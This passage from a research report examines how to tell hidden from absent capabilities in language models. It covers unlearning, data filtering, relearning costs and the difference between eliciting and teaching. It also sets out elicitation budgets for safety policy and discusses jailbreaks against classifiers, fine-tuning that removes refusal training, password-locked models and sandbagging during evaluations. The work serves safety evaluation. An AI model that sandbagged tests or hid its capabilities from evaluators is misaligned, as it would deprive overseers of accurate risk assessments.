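recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method, provided that unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5 percent. This rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because the scores include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70 percent and guessing gives 25, a recovery rate of 88 percent means a score of about 62, or 81 percent of the knowledge above chance. Even so, most of the supposedly removed facts were still in the model.

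Two controls support this reading. In the first, Deeb and Roger made up names and birth years, took a model that had never seen them, and retrained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The baseline for an untaught model in this design is therefore roughly chance, and researchers don't need to pretrain a second model to find it. In the second control, they taught a model the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. This left the facts in place, but accuracy still fell from 98 to 35 percent. Retraining on T brought accuracy on V back to 83 percent.

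After ordinary unlearning of the invented birth years, recovery rates for two of the three methods were below 35 percent, about what guessing would give. Facts that a model learned in a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, so tests that plant facts and then unlearn them could make unlearning look more effective than it is.

A low score on V is weaker evidence than a high one, because practice on T might not expose V if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network. The design also doesn't work for skills such as programming, where practice on some problems is supposed to help with others.

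### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the best-known test of models that were never taught a subject, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. For the final stage of training, a weaker version used a classifier to review the flagged documents and kept almost half of them in the data. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one and did about as well on unrelated subjects.

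O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the kind of biology text they had removed. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as existing post-training safeguards had withstood. Those safeguards included circuit-breaking, which Hofstätter and colleagues had used to hide skills.

Training on ordinary Wikipedia text separated the two groups more clearly. Circuit-breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. Since the text had little to do with the questions, the circuit-broken models must have kept the knowledge. Deeb and Roger's test follows the same logic.

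The filtered models lacked the facts but could still use them when given them. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant abstract in the prompt, these models did well on questions about it, whereas circuit-broken models did badly even when the prompt contained the answer. After fine-tuning, no model still did badly on questions that came with the abstract. Eliciting a correct answer can therefore take one paragraph of prompt or hundreds of millions of training tokens, but the paragraph supplies the missing fact.

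Filtering training data can make knowledge hard to relearn, but it seems to work less well on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content, and found that these were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behavior. The researchers suspect that precise scientific knowledge depends on a small set of documents, while rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests does not.

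### Relearning costs vary widely between studies

In later experiments, the effects of filtering usually lasted longer than those of unlearning, but the amount of training needed to undo filtering differed between studies. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medicine from models trained on educational web pages. Both studies measured how many tokens of text on the removed subject a model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

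| Study and model size | How the researchers removed the subject | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters | Unlearning after pretraining | 13 million |
| | Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| | Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| | Confining biology to certain weights, then deleting them | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion parameters | Filtering | 0.10 million |
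| | Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| | Filtering, plus suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Filtering took 85 million tokens to undo in one study and 100,000 in another, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still resisted relearning after 300 million. The studies differ in subject, model size and training data. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the learning rate and schedule that undid each intervention fastest, while *Deep Ignorance* reports a single learning rate. The token count also depends on what counts as recovery, since a model may get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary long before it can answer questions about them. No fixed number of tokens can therefore separate absent knowledge from hidden knowledge.

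How much longer filtering lasts than unlearning also depends on how thorough the filter is. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) also removed medical knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest models, undoing a filter that removed individual medical words and phrases took 13 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning. Undoing a filter that removed whole documents took only 1.5 times as many. Before retraining, the unlearned model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered ones, but it improved almost immediately. Poor performance before retraining is therefore a bad guide to how long retraining will take.

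Document filters miss passages inside otherwise harmless pages, so a filtered model has usually been taught at least a little of what the filter was meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. If a filtered model relearns the removed material fairly easily, that could be partly because of what the filter let through.

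### Slow relearning without absence

A behavior may take a lot of retraining to recover because it is absent, because it is strongly suppressed, or because the retraining method is weak. For example, Deeb and Roger found that a model trained to resist fine-tuning stopped resisting once they tried a wider range of training settings, and it ended up as accurate as the original model after the same retraining.

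Glarou and Jaggi's results show that relearning can be slow for reasons other than missing training data. They pretrained a model on filtered data, and every 50 steps they also trained it to get worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. At the largest model size, relearning then took about 20 times as much training as it did after filtering alone. Neither model had been trained to predict those documents correctly, so the lack of such training can't explain the difference. The extra training may have erased medical knowledge that the filter missed, or it may have reorganized the network in a way that makes medicine harder to learn. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The models were also small, and even the slower relearning took only 0.01 percent of the tokens used in pretraining.

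*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple mathematical example. Take a network with two weights, a and b, that turns an input x into the output abx. The input is always 1 or −1, and the right answer is x itself, so the loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

When a = 0, the output is always zero whether b is 1 or 0, so it contains no information about the right answer. From (a, b) = (0, 1), one gradient step of size 1 leads to (1, 1), which is a perfect solution. From (0, 0), the gradient is zero, so training never changes the network. Networks that start with no information about the answer can therefore learn at very different speeds, so fast learning is evidence of suppression only if a comparable model that was never taught takes longer.

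Rosati and colleagues argue that a similar effect explains the *Deep Ignorance* results. Different sets of weights can compute the same outputs but respond differently to training. When Rosati and colleagues rewrote the filtered model's weights in an equivalent form, it learned the training questions about as fast as the unfiltered model. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights could make it learn more slowly than the filtered one. They suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance once this effect is taken into account.

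This is a serious reason to doubt that the original gap measures missing knowledge, but the evidence is limited. Rosati and colleagues ran each test three times for 293 steps, far fewer than the 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, and they restrict their conclusion to those runs and that amount of training. On questions outside the training set, the rewritten filtered model still scored somewhat lower than the unfiltered one, although the difference was within the variation between runs. The result also doesn't explain why Wikipedia text undid circuit-breaking but not filtering.

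In a smaller experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained a small language model on a task and then applied unlearning. The model took about 252 steps to relearn the task, while a version never trained on it took about 75, so relearning time ranked the two in the wrong order. The comparison is not exact, because the two versions also differed in performance on other material. But when the researchers rewrote one of the unlearned models in an equivalent form, its relearning time fell from 280 steps to 25, with no change in its outputs or the knowledge it contained.

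## Whether cost removes the line between eliciting and teaching

If no fixed number of steps, tokens or bits separates hidden knowledge from missing knowledge, researchers could stop distinguishing eliciting from teaching and report only how many steps, tokens or bits it takes to produce a behavior.

### The argument from degree

The argument has four steps:

1. For a given model, class of interventions and performance threshold, every behavior has an elicitation cost.
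2. These costs vary by degree, from a few words of prompt to a training run as large as pretraining.
3. Nothing in the definition of cost marks a point where eliciting ends and teaching begins, so any cutoff is somebody's choice.
4. "The behavior was already present" is therefore shorthand for "the behavior was cheap to bring out with this method at this threshold".

Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept the third step and decline to say, for instance, whether a 1,000-bit program that reaches 90 percent accuracy should count as superficial. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang and colleagues do pick a cutoff, defining a problem as impossible for a model when its probability of success is below a bound ε that approaches zero. Almost no problem would meet that definition if taken literally, so in practice they use a bound of 0.023, which follows from their decision to draw 128 samples.

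The fourth step doesn't follow from the third alone. Temperature also varies by degree, but water freezes at a particular temperature that nobody chose. Likewise, the network could change suddenly at some point on a smooth scale of costs, or most behaviors could have either very low or very high costs. Experiments would have to settle this. The argument from degree shows only that the definition of cost doesn't supply a sharp line.

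### What a sharp line would require

Donoway and colleagues suggest that eliciting and teaching differ fundamentally in how much information they take, citing the two EDL patterns and capacity thresholds about 100 times apart. But a gap that large could also appear if researchers picked the two groups of tasks from opposite ends of a continuous range. Showing a difference in kind would require measuring many tasks, chosen without regard to how familiar they are to the model, and finding that few need an intermediate amount of information.

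A more direct test would repeat the experiment in which training a model to multiply beforehand changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation. Researchers could use a tenth of the original multiplication training, then two tenths, and so on, to see whether EDL falls steadily or drops suddenly.

In Donoway and colleagues' toy model, a task is made up of separate concepts, and EDL falls steadily as the number of concepts the learner lacks falls. Each missing concept contributes separately, so the expected EDL is proportional to the number missing. With 100 concepts worth 2 bits each, EDL approaches 200 bits for a learner that lacks them all, 100 bits for one that lacks half and 2 bits for one that lacks a single concept. The curve keeps the same shape, with EDL per example rising until about 179 examples even for a learner that already knows 99 percent of the material. Real networks may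 behave differently, but in this model the teaching pattern shrinks gradually and never becomes the elicitation pattern.

Li and Liu keep the distinction between eliciting and teaching but make it relative to a budget. They say post-training elicits a capability if it makes behaviors in the model's accessible support, meaning those it can already reach within the budget, more reliable. It creates a capability if it adds new behaviors to that set. Two researchers with different budgets can therefore classify the same training run differently without either being wrong.

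Li and Liu also derive what looks like a natural boundary. They treat supervised fine-tuning as if each answer y to a prompt x had an energy

E(x, y) = −β · ln [p_demo(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

where p_demo is the answer's probability in the training demonstrations, p₀ is its probability under the pretrained model, and β is a constant. Training favors answers with low energy. If p₀ is zero for an answer in the demonstrations, the energy becomes infinite and it no longer makes sense to describe training as reweighting what the model already does. Li and Liu interpret this as the boundary between elicitation and creation.

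A softmax output is never exactly zero, so it never reaches that boundary. If the demonstrations always give a certain answer, the size of its energy is 13.8β when the pretrained model gives it a probability of one in a million, and about 1,082β when the probability is 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. The second number is larger, but the formula has no threshold at which an answer becomes too unlikely to elicit.

Li and Liu have a better case with behaviors that require a chain of unlikely steps, because a different method can succeed where more sampling is impractical. If each step of a 20-step solution succeeds 30 percent of the time, a 95 percent chance of getting the whole solution takes about 86 billion complete attempts. Someone who can check each step before continuing needs only about 67 single-step attempts on average. Li and Liu would call this step-by-step search discovery rather than elicitation. But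 the weights are the same in both cases, so the search changes what someone can get out of the model without changing what the model contains.

In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) divide capabilities by the type of method instead of the amount of effort, with prompting and steering on one side and explicit training on the other. Their steering method, UNLOCK, compares the internal activity of two versions of one model, only one of which shows the capability. It converts the difference with a linear map into a direction for a second model, and adds that direction at every layer while the second model runs. A direction from Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters raised the 14-billion-parameter base model's score on AGIEval Math, a set of exam questions, from 61.1 to 71.3 percent, compared with 67.8 percent for the post-trained model of the same size.

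For this division to mark a difference in kind, training would have to supply something that steering cannot. But in its simplest form, steering adds the same vector to a layer's output every time, and training can do the same by changing the layer's bias, a set of weights that the layer adds to its output. Under the Master Key definition, the arbitrary lookup table that Gröger and colleagues stored in one vector per layer would count as latent, while a skill that appeared only after a 26-byte training update would count as absent. The definition is useful for finding out whether a model needs training, but not where a behavior came from.

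### The same weights under different methods

In one set of experiments, the elicitation method changed how early in training a capability seemed to appear. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then tested whether the generators could draw small blue circles, which were missing from the training data. The generators received numbers specifying the color and size instead of words.

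The researchers tried three methods on versions of the model saved during training. Ordinary prompting used the normal numbers for "small" and "blue". Overprompting exaggerated the color, for instance by changing the amounts of red, green and blue from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). The third method added the component for "blue" to the network's internal activity.

With ordinary prompting, the model drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps in some of the five runs and never did in others. The other two methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps. At 7,000 steps, the same weights would therefore count as having the capability under either of those methods but not under ordinary prompting.

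Park and colleagues found a larger gap with photographs of faces. Their generator was trained on images of women without hats but none of women with hats. Ordinary prompting failed to produce women with hats within 2 million steps, but interventions on the model's internal activity began to work at around 500,000.

These results show that whether a capability counts as present depends on the method, but they are also some of the best evidence for a sharp line between eliciting and teaching. None of the three methods worked on the circles before about 6,000 steps, then two of them began to work at about the same time in every run. Park and colleagues conclude that learning a concept is a phase transition, a sudden change in what the network can do, and that prompting may not elicit the concept until much later. If so, the capability appeared at a particular time, regardless of which cutoff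 is used.

The evidence for this is narrow. Both successful methods strengthen the same color signal, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods. None of the three methods involves further training, and training on a few examples might have gotten the model to produce small blue circles before step 6,000. Most of the experiments also used artificial images only 32 pixels wide, and a language model's skills may not arrive so abruptly.

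### Large budgets and interventions that contain the answer

One objection to defining latent behaviors by the cost of eliciting them is that any behavior counts as present if enough training is allowed. Even a network with random weights can learn what a pretrained model does if it is trained as much as the pretrained model was. Research on probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, ran into a similar problem. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point to proofs that the internal activity of a transformer, the usual design for language models, preserves all the information in its input. Asking whether the information is there is therefore pointless, so researchers study how easily a probe can read it.

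When the budget is measured in program length, its useful range has an upper limit that nobody has to choose. The limit is C(T_δ), the length of the shortest program that does the task without a model. Once the budget exceeds it, every model counts as adaptable to the task, even one with random weights, so a claim that a behavior is present is informative only for smaller budgets. The limit exists even though nobody can calculate it, but it doesn't help anyone choose among those smaller budgets.

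Another objection is that the intervention may contain the answer. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to an earlier definition, which counts a training text as memorized if any prompt makes the model produce it, even a prompt that contains the text.

Other interventions are harder to classify as eliciting or teaching. UNLOCK's direction for mathematics comes partly from a post-trained model that is already good at mathematics, so the improvement could come from that model instead of the model being steered. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the size of the improvement depends on what the steered model learned in pretraining, which suggests that the direction doesn't account for all of the improvement.

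Keeping the intervention small and testing it on new questions both help distinguish eliciting from teaching, but even a small intervention could contain a general method for solving those questions.

### When two costs disagree

Two behaviors can rank in opposite orders depending on whether we measure tokens or time. Suppose one behavior takes a single 20-token sentence, which a researcher needed 40 hours to find. Another takes fine-tuning on 50 examples of 200 tokens each, which someone already has, and the whole job takes ten minutes.

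| | Behavior that needs one sentence | Behavior that needs 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text supplied | 20 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| Time for the first person | 40 hours | 10 minutes |
| Time for the next person, who has the sentence or the examples | a few seconds | 10 minutes |

Eliciting the first behavior takes 1/500 as much text as eliciting the second, but it takes the first person to do it 240 times as long. Once the sentence is published, the first behavior takes less time than the second, although the model hasn't changed. If 1,000 people use the sentence, the 40-hour search comes to 2.4 minutes each. Program length leaves out the search, so by that measure the first behavior would have the lower cost from the start.

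The same fine-tuning run can take few or many bits to describe, depending on how it is recorded. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss Liu and co-workers (2024), who compressed the changes from fine-tuning to about one bit per weight and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. For SmolLM3 3B, that still comes to 3 billion bits, 100 times as many as the GSM8K training data take up.

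The safest way to measure a behavior's cost is as a list of numbers, one for each resource. If one behavior takes no more of any resource than another, and less of at least one, its cost is lower by any reasonable standard. Otherwise the order depends on the resource, and anyone who ranks the two has to say which resource they are using. The argument that eliciting and teaching differ only in degree therefore works only for one resource at a time, because no single scale runs from eliciting to teaching.

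### The skill of the person eliciting

A measured cost also depends on how good someone is at eliciting behavior. For instance, Le and colleagues largely succeeded in steering password-locked models where Hofstätter and colleagues had failed.

One remedy is to automate the search for the smallest intervention that works. Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote a program called MiniPrompt to find the shortest prompt that makes a model reproduce a text. It starts with five random tokens and adjusts them for up to 200 steps. If the prompt works, it tries again with one token fewer. If not, it adds five tokens and allows 20 percent more steps. Anyone who runs the program applies roughly the same skill, so results for different texts are comparable.

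Sometimes we want the measured cost to reflect the user's skill. Harding and Sharadin distinguish between what a model can do and what a user can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model's help even if the model cannot create malware itself. To find out, researchers would have to measure the cost for inexperienced programmers, because an expert's result would be misleading.

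### Comparing the cost with a baseline

The best reply to several of these objections is to count a behavior as present only if the model makes it cheaper than it would otherwise be. We can write this as

saving = cost(B, δ | baseline) / cost(B, δ | θ)

A saving of 1 means that the model is no help compared with the baseline, while a saving of 1,000 means that it makes the behavior 1,000 times cheaper. Three existing definitions already use a comparison of this kind, though not always as a ratio:

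| Source | Baseline | Evidence that the behavior is present |
|---|---|---|
| Vergara-Browne and colleagues | The shortest program that does the task without a model | A much shorter program is enough with the model |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | The text itself | A prompt shorter than the text reproduces it |
| Kane and colleagues | A control model | The suspect model learns the behavior with fewer trained parameters |

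A baseline shows when the budget is too large for success to be evidence that the behavior was present. With a budget that large, the baseline succeeds too, as Kane and colleagues found with their controls.

Testing an intervention on a baseline model that lacks the knowledge can also show whether the intervention itself supplies the answer. If it does, it will work on that model too, as biology abstracts did on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

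An experiment in *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) shows how much a baseline can change the interpretation of a result. It used a probe trained to predict from a model's internal activity which test items the model would get wrong. The probe scored 0.58 to 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With shuffled labels, the score was about 0.51, so the probe had detected a real pattern. But the average failure rate of five other models on the same items predicted the errors much better, scoring 0.86 to 0.93. Shuffled labels alone would not have revealed that the probe had mostly detected how difficult the items were for models in general.

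The choice of baseline determines what the saving means. Suppose that three networks need different numbers of training examples to pass a chemistry exam:

| Network | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10 million |
| Pretrained on everything except chemistry | 100,000 |
| Pretrained on everything | 100 |

The fully pretrained network's saving over random weights is a factor of 100,000. The network pretrained without any chemistry also has a saving, by a factor of 100, because it has already learned English and arithmetic. If any saving over random weights counted as presence, chemistry would be present in a network that was never trained on it. The network without chemistry is the better baseline for this question, and the fully pretrained network's saving over it is a factor of 1,000.

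Such a baseline often takes too much compute. One definition of memorization compares models trained with and without a given text, and Schwarzschild and colleagues reject it as impractical because it requires training many models. Using the text's own length as the baseline takes much less compute, but it sometimes gives the wrong answer. For example, a short request to count from 1 to 1,000 produces a long text that the model need not have memorized. Schwarzschild and colleagues leave such cases aside. They also allow stricter baselines, such as the size of the text after ordinary file compression or after compression by a language model that has never seen it. For counting, the length of the shortest program that prints the numbers without a model would be a good baseline, because one line of code is enough.

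Comparing a model with a baseline reduces the influence of the researcher's skill only if the researcher puts the same effort into both. Suppose each prompt has a 1 percent chance of working on either of two identical models. A researcher who tries ten prompts an hour, for 40 hours on the first model and one hour on the second, has a 98 percent chance of success on the first and a 10 percent chance on the second, so the two models would probably look different. Kane and colleagues avoid this in their paired tests by training each model and its control on the same examples for the same number of steps.

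Even with equal effort, training speed can be misleading. Rosati and colleagues' rewritten model relearned far faster than the original, so using the original as the control would make the rewritten model seem to have a hidden behavior that the original lacked. Program length is less prone to this problem because a program for one version can include instructions to convert it into the other. The program lengths for the two versions can therefore differ by no more than the length of those instructions.

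Comparing the cost of eliciting a behavior with a baseline doesn't restore a sharp line between eliciting and teaching, since savings also vary by degree, and a saving in tokens need not match a saving in hours. But the saving over a well-chosen baseline shows how much the model's existing structure contributes, rather than how hard the behavior is to bring out, which is what the raw cost measures. The saving is therefore closer to what people mean when they say that a behavior was already in a pretrained model.

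### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin approach the question through the philosophy of human abilities. They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if and only if it "would reliably succeed" at a task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they intend the account to apply even if models are not agents. Park and colleagues make a related distinction between competence and performance, using the example of a bilingual person who usually speaks only one of their two languages.

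Like a cost definition, this account depends on a choice of test. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether someone can tell Ming vases from forgeries. The tester has to decide which vases to use and what counts as a correct judgment. Success with vases from another dynasty is evidence only if they are similar enough to Ming vases. The tester also needs a threshold for "reliably", much like δ.

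Classifying a capability by its elicitation cost can give a different result from asking whether the prompt elicited it or taught it. Suppose a model tries to solve a problem only when given a sentence that takes 40 hours to find. The elicitation cost is high, but if the sentence only gets the model to try, the model already had the capability. Conversely, a sentence that is easy to find may supply a fact the model never learned. The elicitation cost is then low, but the model could not have answered without that fact, however hard it tried.

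This suggests a way to separate eliciting from teaching without a cutoff. An intervention elicits a capability if it gets the model to try, and teaches one if it gives the model what it needs to succeed. Giving a locked model its password clearly elicits, while supplying an abstract that contains a missing fact clearly teaches. Fifty worked examples could do both, and their cost doesn't show how much of each. A control can help again here, by giving the same examples to a model that lacks the skill. If that model improves just as much, the examples are probably teaching the skill.

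Harding and Sharadin also consider what counts as part of a model. They suggest including anything that stays the same across all evaluations. If a company adds the same instructions to every conversation, those instructions would be part of the model and add nothing to the elicitation cost. If each user had to supply them, they would count toward that cost. The cost can thus fall to zero while the weights stay the same, so anyone who reports it has to say what they treated as part of the model.

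Their account works less well for tendencies, since almost any chatbot would succeed at flattering a user if it tried. Comparing costs with a control avoids this problem because it doesn't assume that the model is trying to do anything.

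## Which budgets matter for safety

We can judge from a model's saving over a baseline how much the model contributes to a dangerous behavior, but not whether anyone will pay the remaining cost. Suppose a model needs $100,000 of fine-tuning before it gives useful help with a cyberattack. Hardly any individual user would spend that much, but a criminal group might, and a large developer spends far more on its next round of training. The budget that matters therefore depends on who or what might elicit the behavior.

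| Who or what brings the behavior out | What runs out first | Measured cost that stands in for it |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user | Attempts | Success rate over a few samples or wordings |
| A skilled attacker who can only send queries | Expertise and time | Hours of expert work, or queries in an automated search |
| Anyone who has the weights | Good examples and compute | The smallest fine-tuning run that works, in examples, tokens or dollars |
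| The developer's next round of training | Chances to reward the behavior | How often the model already shows it, and how much reward it earns |
| Unusual inputs that nobody meant as elicitation | Chance | Probability per use, multiplied by the number of uses |

### Ordinary users

An ordinary user types a request, perhaps rewords it two or three times, and gives up. The best measure of what this budget can elicit is the success rate over a few samples, or over several wordings of one question, as in Faghih and colleagues' experiment.

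A measure such as pass@100 is too generous here because few people ask 100 times and a novice may be unable to tell which answers are correct. If each answer has a 5 percent chance of being correct, someone who asks 20 times has a 64 percent chance of receiving at least one correct answer. But if they pick one of the 20 at random, the chance that it is correct is still only 5 percent.

Companies' safety policies take account of this. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sorted models into safety levels. Its example for the second-lowest level was a model that can provide information about biological weapons that no search engine would find, but too unreliably to be useful. One of the biology thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, concerns "novice" actors, meaning people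 with only a basic relevant technical background. An expert's success with a model is weak evidence about what such people could achieve, unless the expert publishes a method they can copy.

### Skilled attackers who can only send queries

Someone who uses a model through a website or a programming interface can't change its weights or remove the developer's safeguards. These include training the model to refuse and running classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. An attacker has to find a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past these safeguards. That takes expertise and time, so the budget should be measured in hours of skilled work or the number of queries in an automated search.

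To estimate how much effort it takes to elicit a behavior, developers hire red teams, people who attack a system to test it. In 2023, Anthropic planned to release models at its third safety level only after world-class experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from them. The company expected this testing to take "at least many dozens of hours" for each topic.

A few dozen hours without a success are less reassuring than they sound. Suppose a red team finds working attacks at some constant average rate. If it finds none in N hours, the rule of three puts the rate below 3/N per hour with 95 percent confidence. Sixty hours without success therefore rule out only rates above one success per 20 hours, and an equally skilled attacker who works for 200 hours could still expect up to ten. To be 95 percent confident that an attacker with B hours has at most a 5 percent chance of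 success, the team needs

N = B · ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58 · B

hours without a success. Real searches are less regular than this, since people usually try their best ideas first. But few developers can afford 58 times an attacker's hours, so a red team has to be more skilled than the people it stands in for.

The time an attacker has also depends on how quickly the developer reacts. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to fixing newly discovered weaknesses promptly, for example within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. If a harmful project needs a month of working access, the fix should arrive within about two weeks. The attacker would then have to find a second way in, and perhaps a third, so the relevant budget is what the attacker needs to keep access, not just to gain it once.

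Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, required evidence that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to "consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm. It no longer specified a number of hours. According to a footnote, the right pass mark depends on other factors, such as how good the monitoring is and how quickly the company responds to jailbreaks.

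Automation may change which resource runs out first. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to report jailbreaks. The goal covered its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached the goal in October with an automated system, which it tested on its biological weapons classifiers. Such a system helps a developer find weaknesses first. But if attackers obtain comparable tools, expert hours will no longer be a good measure of how much effort an attack takes, and queries or compute will be better.

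### People who have the weights

Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can fine-tune it, and the developer can't monitor them or close their account. Refusal training is a small obstacle. Anthropic assumed in 2023 that fine-tuning could almost certainly remove it for less than 1 percent of the model's training cost.

These attackers are limited by compute and good examples. The best proxy for what they need is the smallest fine-tuning run that works. The relearning experiments on unlearned and filtered models measured this, with results ranging from a single training step to more than 300 million tokens. Which of the two resources runs out first depends on the task. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models often stayed far below their full ability when trained on demonstrations from a weak model, so someone who wants expert-level help may need expert-level examples. Reinforcement learning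 can replace the examples, but only if the model sometimes succeeds already and the attacker can recognize success.

If someone publishes the fine-tuned model, nobody else has to pay for the training. The relevant budget is therefore that of the best-funded person willing to share, not that of a typical user. The developer also cannot take back a released model if someone later finds a cheaper way to elicit the behavior.

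Someone who steals the weights of a closed model is in the same position. For this reason, evaluators following version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy were to assume theft was possible and test models without harmlessness training or other safety mechanisms that might hide the models' capabilities.

### The developer's next round of training

A developer usually does not want to bring out dangerous behavior but may do so by accident. Compute is hardly a limit, because a round of post-training can use far more of it than any elicitation experiment. The risk depends instead on whether the model shows the behavior often enough during training to be rewarded for it.

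If the scoring procedure gives higher scores to answers that show a behavior, training will make that behavior more common. The relevant measures are therefore the behavior's starting probability on the training prompts and the reward it needs to overtake ordinary answers. For tendencies, the comparison with a control model in Kane and colleagues' audits is a better guide, because it indicates which behaviors a model would learn with unusually little training.

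For capabilities such as programming, the next round of training often targets the same skill that could be dangerous. A skill that now requires an elaborate prompt may need no special effort after another round or two, so finding that it can be elicited only with great effort today can serve as an early warning. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes "alert thresholds" for this purpose, which are meant to flag when a model may reach a critical level of capability before the next full assessment.

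### Unusual inputs in deployment

Some behaviors appear when nobody is trying to elicit them, because an ordinary conversation or document happens to contain the right trigger. This depends on chance rather than effort, so the budget is the number of times the model is used, which can be in the billions for a widely used model.

Search effort is a poor measure of how often users will trigger a behavior, because a search program may try prompts that no user would write. The trigger's length in bits can be a good measure if we encode the trigger with a model of what users write. A trigger of b bits then has a probability of 2⁻ᵇ, so a 20-bit trigger appears about once in a million inputs and a 40-bit trigger about once in a trillion. A behavior with many triggers appears more often than any one of them does. For example, a thousand different 30-bit triggers would together appear about once in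 a million inputs, though each appears only about once in a billion.

### Bounding what people can do and what a model might do

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most people could get a model to do by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building software around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most a model might do if inputs in deployment "unlock" dangerous behavior.

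Testers replace people and models they can't trust with stand-ins that are at least as dangerous. A red team stands in for the people. The stand-in for a model is a version built to behave as badly as the real one might if, for example, it had been sandbagging (performing badly on purpose) during the test.

Judging a red team means comparing its labor and skill with those of the likely attackers. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone terrorists. The team probably has more people than all the likely attackers combined, and each member is probably more skilled. Both the team and the attackers can use better methods that other researchers publish. The comparison fails for a model with public weights, because no team can match the labor and skill of everyone who does machine learning research.

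Bounding the risk from the model itself requires a different budget. An evaluator who doesn't know the password to a password-locked model may have to collect expert demonstrations and fine-tune the model to see what it can do, but in deployment a single sentence that happens to contain the password is enough to unlock the behavior. Because the evaluator's effort doesn't indicate how easily the behavior will appear, evaluators shouldn't stop at the effort a plausible attacker would make. They should do whatever it takes to elicit the model's best performance, as long as they can distinguish this from teaching it something new.

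OpenAI lists separate safeguards against malicious users and against misaligned models that cause harm by themselves. If a model is able and inclined to sandbag, OpenAI plans either to find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or to make a cautious upper estimate of how the model would have done without it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts can be expected to cause little harm. It acknowledges as a limitation of its assessment that covert capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

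The developer's next round of training doesn't fit either purpose well. It produces a different model, which needs its own tests.

### How safety policies set the budget

Anthropic's 2023 policy came very close to formally defining a latent capability. A model belonged to the third safety level if it could do one of two dangerous things, either immediately or with post-training techniques that cost "less than 1% of the total training cost". One was to show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as succeeding at 50 percent of a list of tasks. In the notation of this report, δ was 50 percent and b was 1 percent of the training cost. The policy also specified the class of interventions, which covered the best methods known at the time, including fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through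 many steps).

A budget set as a share of training cost is easy to calculate, but it grows with the size of the model rather than with what an attacker can spend. One percent is $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train and $10 million for one that cost $1 billion, even though the people who might misuse the more expensive model have no more money to spend.

According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced the 1 percent figure in October 2024 with a general requirement to match the efforts it expects from potential adversaries, because new research can make specific methods outdated. Under version 2.2, researchers had to show that they could not elicit sufficiently useful results even with enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers". They also had to consider what such attackers could gain from scaffolding,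 fine-tuning and expert prompting.

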